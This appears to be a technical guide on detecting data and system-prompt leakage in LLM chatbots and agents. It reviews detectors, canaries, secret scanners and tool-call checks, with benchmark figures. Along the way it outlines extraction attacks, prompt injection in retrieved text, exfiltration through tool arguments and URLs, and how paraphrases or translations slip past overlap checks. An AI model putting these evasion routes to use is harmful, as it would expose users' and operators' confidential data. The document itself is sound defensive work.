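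Requests outside the agent's job matter for leakage because many sound like normal work. A question about a supplier's contract would suit a purchasing assistant but not a furniture shop's chatbot, and a list of forbidden requests is unlikely to mention it. In the Uber test, a judge with only a forbidden list caught 87.2% of attacks but 14.5% of out-of-scope requests. Giving the judge both lists instead of only the allowed list raised the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy.

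These results probably overstate how well the method works. Uber was testing its own product, and the correct label for each message came from the same list of allowed requests that the judge read. The test therefore measures how well the judge follows the list, and cannot reveal leaks that the list doesn't account for. The attacks also came from templates. In a separate comparison using queries for one of Uber's production agents, the model Uber chose as its judge approved 15% of the adversarial queries.

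Uber had accepted that rate to avoid blocking customers. The chosen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. The smallest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, approved only 11% of the same adversarial queries but rejected between a third and a half of the legitimate requests.

However, the list does not help determine whether a user is allowed to see the information, because a question about where an order is going fits the shop assistant's job no matter who asks it.

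### Reading the question with the retrieved text

A detector placed after the document search can compare the user's question with the retrieved passages. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model called nokast-secureRAG to do this. The model takes the question and passages together, writes a short explanation and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

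Rai used a language model to generate 5,233 labelled pairs and had a larger model from a different family label them again without access to the first labels. The two sets of labels matched for 95% of the pairs. He then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on 3,835 of the pairs with matching labels and tested it on 659 others.

He also built 120 pairs of documents to test whether detectors take context into account. Both documents in a pair contain the same sentence, which is a legitimate instruction in one and an attack in the other. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article. The last column shows how often a detector labelled both documents correctly.

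| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Both documents correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before tuning | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Meta's classifier, caught 90% of attacks but flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless records, many of which were manuals and how-to guides. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that the larger, 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of harmless agent tasks, but this figure comes from the developers of a rival classifier. Waibl and colleagues found that the same version flagged only about 0.5% of harmless prompts from injection datasets, so the false-positive rate seems to depend heavily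 on the harmless texts in the test.

The question added little. When Rai gave his model only the retrieved text, recall fell from 99.4% to 98.7% and the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, or about four more false alarms among 342 harmless records. The special pairs don't isolate the question's effect, because the documents in each pair also differ. Most of the improvement over the other detectors therefore probably comes from training on this kind of text.

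The test measures injection, so every attack is in the retrieved text and the user's question is always harmless. Roughly a tenth of the malicious records try to extract personal data, so the method could help with the furniture shop's poisoned support ticket, but it would not help with a customer who asks for the price list. When Rai removed the retrieved text and left only the question, the model caught nothing.

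The test data also resemble the training data, since the same model generated both. Rai found no near-duplicates, and 80% of the four-word sequences in the malicious test documents were new. But the same attack templates appear in both sets, inside different documents. Liu found that detectors learn the form of their training data, which is a reason to expect lower recall on other data.

Rai's one outside test used 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of planted falsehoods. The tuned model caught 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% before tuning. This doesn't settle the matter, because the passages contain false facts and no instructions, so the model was never meant to catch them. However, tuning apparently made it less likely to flag anything other than what it was tuned to catch.

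### AdvGuard: links between queries

The methods above judge each message, or each question with its documents, separately. AdvGuard also looks for signs that an attacker is repeatedly rewording the same request. It reads only the user's messages, so the operator need not supply the system prompt or the model's replies. It processes each new message as follows.

1. A DeBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on attempts to extract system prompts, scores the message alone. AdvGuard blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
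2. If the message passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier message in the session. It links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold set from 10,000 harmless queries. The link's weight is the similarity.
3. Linked messages form groups, and AdvGuard adds up the weights in each group. A long series of reworded requests gets a high total.
4. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test compares its total with those of the other groups. Grubbs' test, as it is called, uses G = (largest total − mean total) ÷ standard deviation. AdvGuard investigates the group further if G is too large to be likely by chance, at a significance level of 1%.
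5. A graph neural network then classifies the group from the strength and arrangement of its links. If it labels the group an attack, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

The last step exists because honest users also reword things. Someone editing a letter with the assistant's help may send dozens of similar messages. The total doesn't show whether the messages form a chain, where each resembles the one before it, or a star, where they all resemble one original. The network can take this arrangement into account, though neither shape proves an attack.

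AdvGuard caught at least 91% of the attacks in each of the four sets in the earlier table and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Nayan and colleagues then mixed the attacks into three collections of real or realistic conversations, where harmless messages also resemble one another. AdvGuard caught every attack and flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless messages, while Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard caught 85% to 90% of the attacks. When all four kinds of attack were mixed together, AdvGuard caught 98% to 99% of them.

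In a more demanding test, PLeak and LeakAgent could adjust their queries to the responses they received. They recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The targets were small or old models, including GPT-2.

#### The first 30 messages

AdvGuard's main limitation is that it works as an ordinary classifier until there are 30 linked messages. A customer who asks which guidelines the assistant follows and then asks for their exact wording has sent only two messages, so AdvGuard does not use the graph. Starting earlier did not work well in the tests. In one representative case, recall was 61.8% with a minimum of 10 messages and 98.0% with 30.

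The classifier's accuracy without the graph is unclear. In one experiment, it caught at least 95% of attacks and flagged at most 1.2% of harmless prompts. In another, on the conversation collections, it caught 69% of attacks and flagged as many as 18.3% of harmless messages. The experiments used different data, and Nayan and colleagues do not explain the gap. An operator whose users mostly have short chats should plan for the worse figures.

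The graph cannot act on the first 29 linked messages, so the 100% recall in conversations probably includes messages whose group was flagged later, even if the model had already answered them. The harmless traffic consists of conversations, but the attacks are streams of separate queries, so the test does not include someone who gradually steers a conversation towards the system prompt.

A false alarm also does more harm than with an ordinary filter, because AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session. Nayan and colleagues describe nine harmless queries for each attack. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 3.4% with almost perfect recall means about 23% of the flagged messages are harmless. The F1 score would be about 87%, but the paper reports 98.1%, so either the ratio or the score is wrong.

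Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard is weaker when sessions are very short or an attacker uses several identities.

### Risk scores for a whole conversation

A detector that also reads the replies can track what the user has already learned. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, calculate three signals after each exchange: how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive detail it has accumulated, and how much less often the model now refuses. The simplest version combines them as

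risk = α × drift + β × accumulation + γ × falling refusals, where α + β + γ = 1.

On a benchmark of eight-turn conversations, this weighted score had an AUC of about 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. A small neural network did much better, with an AUC of 0.919 on human-written conversations that were not in its training data.

The accumulation signal, which counts personal details, is the most relevant to leakage because it should detect someone piecing together a profile of a person from harmless facts. But the count cannot distinguish a history lesson from stalking. In the benchmark, the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and could contain more names and places than the conversations about fictional targets, so the signal could be higher for the harmless ones.

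An operator may do just as well by giving an existing guardrail model the whole transcript. A small version of Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997 on the same human-written conversations, but Llama Guard 3 1B scored only 0.695. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in topic may have made them easy to tell apart. Mishra and colleagues also included several kinds of harmful conversation, so these figures don't measure how well the models detect leakage attempts in particular.

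*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a more general objection to averaging risk over a conversation. If nine messages score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.14, and the detector would probably let the conversation continue.

### LeakSealer: groups of past interactions

LeakSealer learns from an application's own history, which can include many users. Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025), in *LeakSealer*, designed it to read each prompt together with the model's answer. It therefore cannot stop a request from reaching the model, but it can hold back the reply. (Methods that check only the reply are a separate matter.)

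LeakSealer starts with a log of past interactions. An embedding model turns each one into 1,024 numbers, which LeakSealer reduces to 50 and then 10. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups interactions with similar numbers and sets aside any that don't fit a group. For the furniture shop, one group might contain questions about late deliveries and another might contain requests for customers' phone numbers.

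A human reviewer then looks at a few representatives of each group, plus the outliers, and decides whether they break the rules. LeakSealer gives every interaction in a group the label of its representatives. It then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the labelled interactions and uses it to score new interactions. When new topics or attacks appear, the operator repeats the clustering on recent data and has someone label the new representatives.

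Panebianco and colleagues tested it on 1,048 interactions with a retrieval system containing invented e-mails, invoices and prescriptions. A typical question asks for a named person's e-mail address. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 and four general models used as judges. The table shows the results on the 20% of interactions held out for testing. The false positive rates are calculated from the published figures, which imply that about half of the interactions were leaks.

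| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 95% | 88% | about 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 31% | 91% | about 3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 87% | about 9% |
| Ministral 8B as judge | 59% | 60% | about 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) as judge | 46% | 60% | about 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 45% | 76% | about 14% |

LeakSealer caught by far the most leaks, but it also raised about four times as many false alarms as Llama Guard. Llama Guard's low recall is partly due to the threshold of 0.5. Across all thresholds, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84 for Llama Guard and 0.97 for LeakSealer, a much smaller gap than the difference in recall at 0.5.

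The comparison also favours LeakSealer in three ways. First, Panebianco and colleagues put every question to the retrieval system twice, once with an instruction not to leak personal data and once without, and then split the interactions at random. As a result, about 80% of the test interactions had a question that was also in the training data, with another answer. Second, the reviewers counted an answer as a leak only if it added to what the question already revealed about a person. LeakSealer could learn this rule from its examples, but the judges' instructions did not include it. Third, the labelling step used the correct labels from the dataset, whereas a real reviewer would make some mistakes.

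On this data, the method's labelling step, which gives each group a single label, was correct for only 75% of past interactions. A classifier trained on those labels was 91% accurate on new interactions, which is odd unless it somehow corrected many of the labelling errors.

The study gives mixed results on whether guardrails are weaker at catching leakage than other harmful content. Llama Guard 3 caught 31% of the personal-data leaks, 38% of the toxic chats in one public dataset and 79% of the harmful texts in another. GPT-4o caught a larger share of the leaks than of the toxic chats.

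The dataset does not record who asked each question or whether they were entitled to the answer, so a customer's request for her own address would count as a leak. LeakSealer could suit an application that should never reveal personal details, but the furniture shop would also have to check the customer's identity.

### Delay, data and logs

Researchers measured the delays below on different hardware, so small differences mean little.

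| Method | Added delay | What the operator needs | Signs of trouble in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Under 1 ms | Someone to maintain the patterns | One rule flags many ordinary messages |
| Similarity search | About 8 ms | Stored examples for each application | Many flags match the same stored example |
| Fine-tuned classifier | About 6–13 ms | Labelled messages, and retraining after changes | Flags jump after a product change |
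| LLM judge with a purpose | 95 ms (median) | A written policy and hardware for a large model | Time-outs, unreadable answers, or different verdicts on one text |
| nokast-secureRAG | 293–404 ms (median) | Labelled pairs of questions and documents | Flags on manuals and how-to guides |
| AdvGuard | 33 ms on average, 99 ms at the 99th percentile | Session identifiers, 10,000 harmless queries and labelled sessions | A late block after many similar messages |
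| LeakSealer | Has to wait for the model's answer | A log of prompts and answers, and a reviewer | Leaks and proper answers in the same group |

The 95-millisecond figure for a judge comes from Uber, which ran the model on its own servers. Models it called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not consistently respond within 100 milliseconds. A judge also adds at least one model call to every message, which makes it one of the more expensive methods to run. nokast-secureRAG is slow for its size because it writes an explanation before each label, but it takes only 37 milliseconds per item when processing 32 at once.

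False alarms are fairly easy to find, because the log records each block and customers complain. Missed attempts are harder to find, because the log records them as ordinary allowed messages. Reviewers can find some of them by reading a random sample of allowed messages and the replies. Uber first runs its filter in shadow mode, recording decisions on live traffic without enforcing them, so the team can correct the list of allowed requests before the filter blocks any customer requests.

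A late block by AdvGuard is a reason to review the session, because the model may already have revealed part of the system prompt. LeakSealer's log needs its own protection because it contains every answer in which the model disclosed someone's data.

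## Checking the response for data that should not be there

A response can be easier to judge than a request because the operator often knows the protected data in advance. An attacker can ask for the furniture shop's system prompt in many ways, but every successful attack puts some of the prompt's content into the reply. The shop has copies of its system prompt, passwords and customer records, so it can search the reply for them without guessing what the user intended.

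Checking the response works best when the leak is an exact piece of text, such as a password or a copied sentence. A model can disclose a fact in new words, in another language or through hints, and a search for known text will miss it. Finding an address in a reply also doesn't show whether the reader is allowed to see it. An output check covers only the reply, so data that leaves through a tool call needs other controls.

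### Personal-data recognisers

Presidio's README lists the methods that the tool combines:

- **Patterns** find text with the right form, such as 16 digits in groups of four.
- **Checksums** rule out numbers that cannot be valid. For a payment card, the test doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 it is 30, so the number passes, as would about one random number in ten.
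- **Context words** nearby, such as "card", make a match more credible.
- **Named-entity models** find names and places, which have no fixed format.

Some patterns are much weaker than others. Presidio's FAQ gives the example of a driver's licence number, which could be any nine-digit number. If the furniture shop uses nine-digit order numbers, its ordinary replies could trigger the licence recogniser.

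Presidio's published accuracy varies a lot between tests.

| Test | Texts | What counts as a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PIIBench* | Ten public English collections | Exact position and type | 15.2% | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| *REDACT* | Synthetic records in 25 languages | Right type, any overlap | Not given | Not given | 19.5% |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Maths tutoring chats | Correct text span | 25.4% | 74.7% | 37.9% |

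*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) shows how recognisers can over-block. Presidio found about three-quarters of the personal details, but three-quarters of what it flagged was harmless, largely because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. The prices, dimensions and delivery dates in a shop's replies could cause similar errors.

The lowest score is harder to interpret. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio had an F1 of only 12.8% on e-mail addresses, although their format is among the most recognisable of any personal detail. The rule-based checks in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) scored 100% on them in its developers' own test. Presidio's score may be low only because it and the benchmark mark the start and end of an address differently. Presidio also found none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench*, possibly because they were invented and failed the checksum. Even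 so, it had the highest overall score of the eight systems tested.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) breaks recall down by the kind of detail, which is more useful to an operator. Presidio found 23% of details written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. It also found only 7% of highly sensitive details, which include health, religion and dates of birth. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to extract the same details, found 74% and 77% of the highly sensitive ones. Presidio's scores are lower partly because the benchmark's 51 types of detail include some it was never built to find, but an operator who relies on its defaults has the same gaps. In the test by *SurrogateShield* (2026), those gaps included street addresses and postal codes. The furniture shop most needs to protect this data, so it would have to add a recogniser for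 it.

#### Newer models

Hsu and Berlin (2026) tested four trained recognisers in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. For each type of data, they set each recogniser's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The table shows the recognisers' recall on AI4Privacy, a collection of synthetic texts in eight languages.

| Data | Hsu and Berlin's model | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
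|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | Not compared |
| US Social Security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | Not compared | Not compared |

Hsu and Berlin, who work for Cisco, built the model in the first column. They also wrote the definitions that GPT-5 Mini used to label the data for these figures. When the same output is scored against the dataset's original labels, their model's recall on Social Security numbers falls from 92.3% to 23.7%. The original labels count many bare numbers as Social Security numbers, while the new ones require some context, such as a mention of social security. Two other language models reviewed a sample of disagreements between the two sets of labels, covering five types of number, and chose the new labels about 70% of the time.

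Requiring context is sensible for most text, but in a chat it could cause an output check to miss leaked data. If a user asks for a customer's tax number and the model replies with only the number, the context is in the question. An output check should therefore probably read the question along with the reply.

Detection also varies by language. Hsu and Berlin's model found 100% of the card, Social Security and tax numbers covered by both sets of labels in English, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

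Other tests show more false alarms. In *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), OpenAI Privacy Filter found about two-thirds of the personal details in legal and medical texts, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was correct. Those texts appear to come from SPY, a benchmark that labels only details about a text's author, so a tool that correctly finds someone else's phone number would be marked wrong. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that dates caused 44.5% of the same filter's false alarms in a small synthetic test. Such false alarms would be a nuisance for a shop that often quotes delivery dates.

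Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* gives the best personal-data detector a score of 0.65 and the best jailbreak detector 0.81. The scores come from different tests of different tasks, marking each personal detail in a text and judging a whole prompt, so the gap between them is not strong evidence that guardrails are weaker on leakage. Guardrails AI also makes the top-scoring product in both categories.

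#### Whose details?

A recogniser flags a customer's address whether the reader is that customer or a stranger. It may also flag the shop's own phone number. Hsu and Berlin's model deliberately includes business numbers, while OpenAI's filter is meant to detect only private ones. An operator can reduce these errors by exempting the shop's published contact details and the logged-in customer's own details, though the second exemption is safe only if the login is reliable.

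Recognisers also miss facts that identify someone indirectly. For example, a reply that says a customer lives in the only house opposite the station contains no address for a pattern to match.

### Secret scanners

A secret scanner looks for passwords, API keys and other credentials. Many keys have a fixed form. Amazon's long-term access key identifiers, for example, start with AKIA and have 20 characters. A pattern for such a key is quick to run and rarely matches ordinary text.

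For secrets with no fixed form, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0, and a string with many different characters in equal numbers has a high one. In "password", one letter appears twice and six appear once, which gives 2.75 bits per character. A string of eight different characters has 3 bits, the most possible at that length. The difference is too small to separate a random eight-character password from an ordinary word. Entropy works better on long keys, but long tracking codes and session identifiers look random too, so a scanner that relies on it will flag some of them.

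Scanners for known formats may cover only a minority of real secrets. GitGuardian's *Secrets Detection Vendors* (2026) reports that generic secrets, such as passwords and custom tokens, make up about 70% of the secrets the company finds for its customers. A scanner can sometimes confirm that a key is live by trying it with the service that issued it, but generic secrets cannot be checked this way. GitGuardian sells a scanner that looks for both kinds, so it has an interest in stressing the difference.

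GitGuardian also advises against testing scanners with made-up secrets, because a good engine is designed to ignore values such as "password123". That makes sense for a scanner that searches years of source code, but it is a weakness for a chatbot, since a developer may well have typed a simple password into the system prompt. The operator should also give the output check a list of its actual secrets to search for exactly.

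Rule-based scanning is fast enough to add almost no delay to a response. GitGuardian's rule-based engine scans about 100 megabytes a second on one thread, so a 5-kilobyte reply would take about 0.05 milliseconds. The company estimates that scanning the half-terabyte it processes each day would cost over $10,000 with a language model, compared with tens of cents with rules.

A scanner still misses a key that the model describes, splits up or gives only in part. It can also block harmless replies, such as one that explains an error message by repeating the key the user just pasted, or one that quotes a sample key from public documentation.

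### Canaries

Rebuff and Vigil put canaries in the system prompt, which are random hexadecimal strings enclosed in special characters. The strings are 8 characters long in Rebuff and 16 in Vigil, and Vigil creates a new one for each conversation. When a canary appears in a reply, the tool raises an alarm, and Rebuff can also add the user's message to its database of known attacks.

A match is strong evidence of a leak. There are about 4.3 billion possible strings of 8 hexadecimal characters, so a particular one is very unlikely to appear by chance. False alarms are therefore rare, except when a developer prints the prompt while testing.

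A missing canary is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the default canaries almost never appeared in the leaks that Gakh and Bahsi tested. Moving the canary to the middle of the instructions did not help Vigil and helped Rebuff only slightly. In manual tests, the model seemed to treat the characters around Vigil's canary as comment markers, and it left the comment out when it repeated its instructions. A model might be less likely to skip a canary written as ordinary content, such as the name of an invented sofa, but Gakh and Bahsi did not test this.

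Their repair for Rebuff was to instruct the model to include the canary when someone asks for the system prompt. This caught far more leaks, but a match may now mean only that a user asked about the model's instructions and the model printed the canary without disclosing anything else.

A canary also covers only the text that contains it. One in the system prompt cannot reveal that the model has disclosed a price list or a customer's address. The shop could put a different marker in each confidential document so that a match would identify the document. It could also plant fake credentials, often called honeytokens, as in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which scans an agent's output for them. In each case, a summary, translation or partial copy can omit the marker and still disclose the secret.

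### Overlap with protected text

An operator can instead compare the reply with the protected text itself. This works even if the model leaves out the canary, though Gakh and Bahsi expect it to take more computation. One simple measure is the share of the system prompt's sequences of *n* consecutive words that reappear in the reply. This is like garak's score for system prompts, but uses words instead of characters.

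Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt contains this rule:

> Never offer more than ten percent off a sofa without manager approval.

The rule has 12 words, so it contains 10 three-word sequences, from "never offer more" to "without manager approval". The table shows the overlap for four possible replies, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Reply | Sequences that match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
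| "My rule is: never offer more than ten percent off a sofa without manager approval." | All 10 | 1.0 |
| "My rule is: never offer more than 10 percent off a sofa without manager approval." | 7 | 0.7 |
| "I can knock a tenth off the price, but my boss has to agree to anything bigger." | None | 0.0 |
| "This week's advertised deal is ten percent off a sofa." | "ten percent off", "percent off a", "off a sofa" | 0.3 |

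The paraphrase discloses the whole rule but scores 0, while the harmless advertisement scores 0.3. Any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase would also flag the advertisement. A translation would also score 0.

A small *n* produces matches on common phrases, but with a large *n*, a single changed word breaks many matches. In the second reply, writing "10" for "ten" removes three of the ten sequences.

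As with garak's score, leaking a short secret from a long prompt barely raises the score. If this rule is part of a 600-word system prompt, a verbatim copy of it scores less than 2%. The operator can avoid this by scoring each confidential sentence separately or by looking for the longest run of copied words. The operator should also leave out the parts of the prompt that customers are meant to hear. Otherwise, an assistant that correctly recites the return policy will appear to be leaking its instructions.

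Attackers can evade plain matching by asking for the text in an altered form. Comparing embeddings can catch some paraphrases and translations, but it can also flag legitimate answers, because an answer about discounts will be close in meaning to a rule about discounts.

### Judging meaning with a language model

An LLM judge can read the shop's rule and the paraphrase together and decide whether the reply discloses the rule. It may also recognise a translation or a fact the reader could work out from the reply. The judge needs the protected text to do this well, so the operator has to trust whoever hosts the judge with that text. The reply could contain text that influences the judge's decision.

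Guard models and LLM judges often disagree about what counts as a leak. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 125,000 replies from five language models. The prompts used 55 jailbreak techniques to ask for 70 kinds of personal detail about 50 people, most of them named in the Enron e-mails, a public collection of company messages. The guard models and judges gave widely different verdicts on the same replies. Some counted advice on finding a person's details as a leak, while others required an actual detail. Some also misread replies. AprielGuard reported that an encoded reply contained a nine-digit number resembling a taxpayer number, but the reply decoded to a harmless phrase.

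PrivacyEvalClaw, which Nakka and colleagues built in response to this disagreement, is an agent that investigates each reply before giving a verdict:

1. It reads the prompt and reply, forms a first opinion and decides what evidence is missing.
2. It chooses from 33 tools, including guard models, personal-data recognisers, decoders and a language model that answers specific questions about the reply.
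3. If the tools disagree, it can call another tool that checks their claims against the reply's actual text.
4. It revises its opinion and continues until more evidence is unlikely to change the result. Its instructions suggest two to four tool calls for simple cases.
5. It writes a report with a verdict on disclosure. The report also records separately whether the model refused and whether it gave help that could expose someone's data.

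Nakka and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on a sample of 350 replies. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best single guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote of 5 LLM judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
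| Best single LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

People labelled 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, so calling every reply a leak would have agreed with them 62% of the time. The majority vote of guard models agreed with them less often. This is a good reason not to use a general safety verdict as a leakage check, although many of those models were built to judge harm, not disclosure.

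The agent's advantage over a single judge is less impressive. With Qwen3.5-27B, it beat the best single judge by less than one percentage point. Several of the percentages cannot have been calculated from all 350 replies, so the methods may have had slightly different test sets. The result with Qwen3.6-Plus is better, but there is no figure for that model without the tools to compare it with.

The tools seem to improve the explanations more than the verdicts. Nakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare the full agent's reports with those of simpler versions. Against a version without tools, the full agent won about 99% of comparisons on investigation quality, but on outcome it won 47% and lost 27%. Against a version without guard models, it won 24% of the outcome comparisons and lost 34%.

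The definition of a leak also limits what the results mean for an operator. PrivacyEvalClaw counts any specific, personal-looking value linked to a person as a leak, whether or not it is true. As far as the researchers know, the Enron e-mails did not contain the values their prompts asked for, so many of the "disclosures" are probably invented. This definition is reasonable for testing whether a model complies with an attack, but the furniture shop can check an address against its own records to find out whether it belongs to a real customer.

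Each PrivacyEvalClaw verdict used about 114,000 tokens and cost about 2.6 cents, compared with 0.18 cents for a single judge without tools. Checking 100,000 replies would cost $2,620 with PrivacyEvalClaw and $179 with the single judge. PrivacyEvalClaw is therefore better suited to auditing a sample of logged replies than to checking every reply before a customer gets it.

### Blocking, redacting or logging

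The right action depends on how certain the finding is and whether the rest of the reply is useful. A live key or a canary justifies blocking the reply, because a customer has no legitimate need for either. If the reply only weakly overlaps with the system prompt, logging it or sending it to a judge is better than blocking it.

Redaction suits a useful reply that contains one detail that should not be there. Presidio can replace, mask, hash or encrypt what it finds, according to LinuxLinks' *Natural Language Processing*. But redaction needs more exact detection than blocking, because a tool that finds only half of a phone number will leave the other half in the reply. In *REDACT*, OpenAI Privacy Filter had an F1 of 51.2% when any overlap counted as a match and 17.1% when the positions had to be exact. Some inexact matches may be harmless, such as one that includes an extra space, but an operator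 should test redaction on exact positions.

Labelling the type of data correctly also matters if the operator blocks some types and only logs others. Hsu and Berlin give an example in which Fastino's GLiNER2 labelled a credit card number as a phone number. A shop that allows phone numbers would have let the card number through.

Redaction can also leave enough detail to identify someone. If the shop's assistant removes a name but keeps the street, the order and the delivery date, a neighbour may still know who the customer is. If a reply is about another customer's order, blocking it is usually safer than redacting it.

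*SurrogateShield* replaces personal details with realistic substitutes before the text goes to an outside model, then restores the originals in the reply that the user sees. In its developers' test of 1,124 queries, no labelled detail reached the model unprotected. This protects the user's data from the model's provider, but it does not protect one customer's data from another customer, because the restored reply contains the real details.

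Logging alone does not stop a leak, but it is useful for trying out a new check or finding a pattern over several replies. A log should record the type of data and where it appeared, but not the secret itself, because the log could also leak. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a defence that keeps a running estimate of how much an agent has leaked. It removes suspicious words from the output when the estimate reaches 90% of a set limit, and blocks the output at 100%. This is a sensible defence against an attacker who extracts a secret in small pieces.

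### Replies that appear word by word

Many chat applications stream a reply, showing each part as the model writes it. A check that waits for the complete reply then finds a leak only after the user has read it. Deleting the message from the screen may limit the damage, but the user may already have copied it, and a program that receives the text directly can keep it.

The safest solution is to hold back the whole reply until the check ends. The check may be quick. The three-layer framework of Ahmed and colleagues, which includes an audit of the output before delivery, added a median of 61 milliseconds. Most of the wait comes from generating the reply, so if a model takes six seconds to write an answer, the customer looks at an empty screen for that long.

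As a compromise, the application can hold back only the most recent text. To catch a string of up to *L* characters before any of it appears, it must hold back the last *L* − 1 characters. For a 40-character key, that is 39 characters, or about seven words, a delay a customer would hardly notice. The application must also join each new piece to the held text before searching, or it will miss a key split across two pieces.

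This works well for known keys, exact passwords and canaries. It is less reliable for personal details, because the words that show what a number is may come after it. Holding back a full sentence gives a recogniser more context but requires more checks. On Hsu and Berlin's hardware, their model took about 20 milliseconds per input and OpenAI Privacy Filter took about 174. Checking a ten-sentence reply one sentence at a time would therefore add roughly 0.2 seconds with their model or 1.7 seconds with Privacy Filter.

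Overlap scores and judges need even more text. A single sentence may look harmless when the reply as a whole discloses a rule, and the first sentences are already on the screen by the time the check has enough evidence. An operator could stream answers to general questions but hold back the full reply for checking if the model has received confidential documents or customer records.

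## Controlling data access and tool calls

An agent can leak data without showing any of it to the user. For example, the furniture shop's assistant can send an order record in the arguments of its e-mail tool while its chat reply mentions only the return request. An agent with more tools can write private text into a shared document, or add it to a web address and open the page, which sends the text to whoever runs the site. A chat window that loads images automatically can leak data the same way if the model puts the data in an image's address.

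In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) connected an assistant to live Gmail and Notion (a service for shared documents) and tested whether an outside party could learn private facts that the assistant held. The assistant disclosed 34.7% of the protected items even with PrivacyChecker, a defence that asks a language model to look for privacy violations as the assistant works. The assistant's actions gave the facts away, so a search of its messages for private text would have found nothing. This was a staged test, not a theft from real users, but the outside party used only ordinary requests with no hidden instructions.

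An operator can check each action before the agent takes it, or limit what the agent can read and where it can send data so that fewer actions need checking.

### Judging each action

A guardrail can check the text that a tool returns to the agent and the calls that the agent makes. Mozilla.ai tested open-source models on both tasks in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*

For incoming text, it tested ten injection detectors on e-mails and tables from BIPIA, all containing planted instructions, and on 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection. The table shows four of the detectors. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

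| Detector | Attacks caught in e-mails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Protect AI's classifier, version 2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard performed well, but Liu found that PIGuard's training data contains BIPIA inputs, so the high recall here may not carry over to a company's own e-mails. The harmless prompts also came from a different collection, so the test does not measure how often a detector would flag an ordinary e-mail.

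For outgoing calls, Mozilla.ai tested two general-purpose judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 examples from HammerBench, a collection of correct and faulty function calls. The models judged whether each call named an existing function, included enough parameters and suited the user's request. GLIDER caught 32% of the faulty calls and FlowJudge caught 4%. Fewer than half of the calls they flagged were faulty, even though most of the calls in the test were. Giving FlowJudge three worked examples raised its recall to about 52%, but its verdicts on the same calls varied a lot between runs (Cohen's κ was about 0.27).

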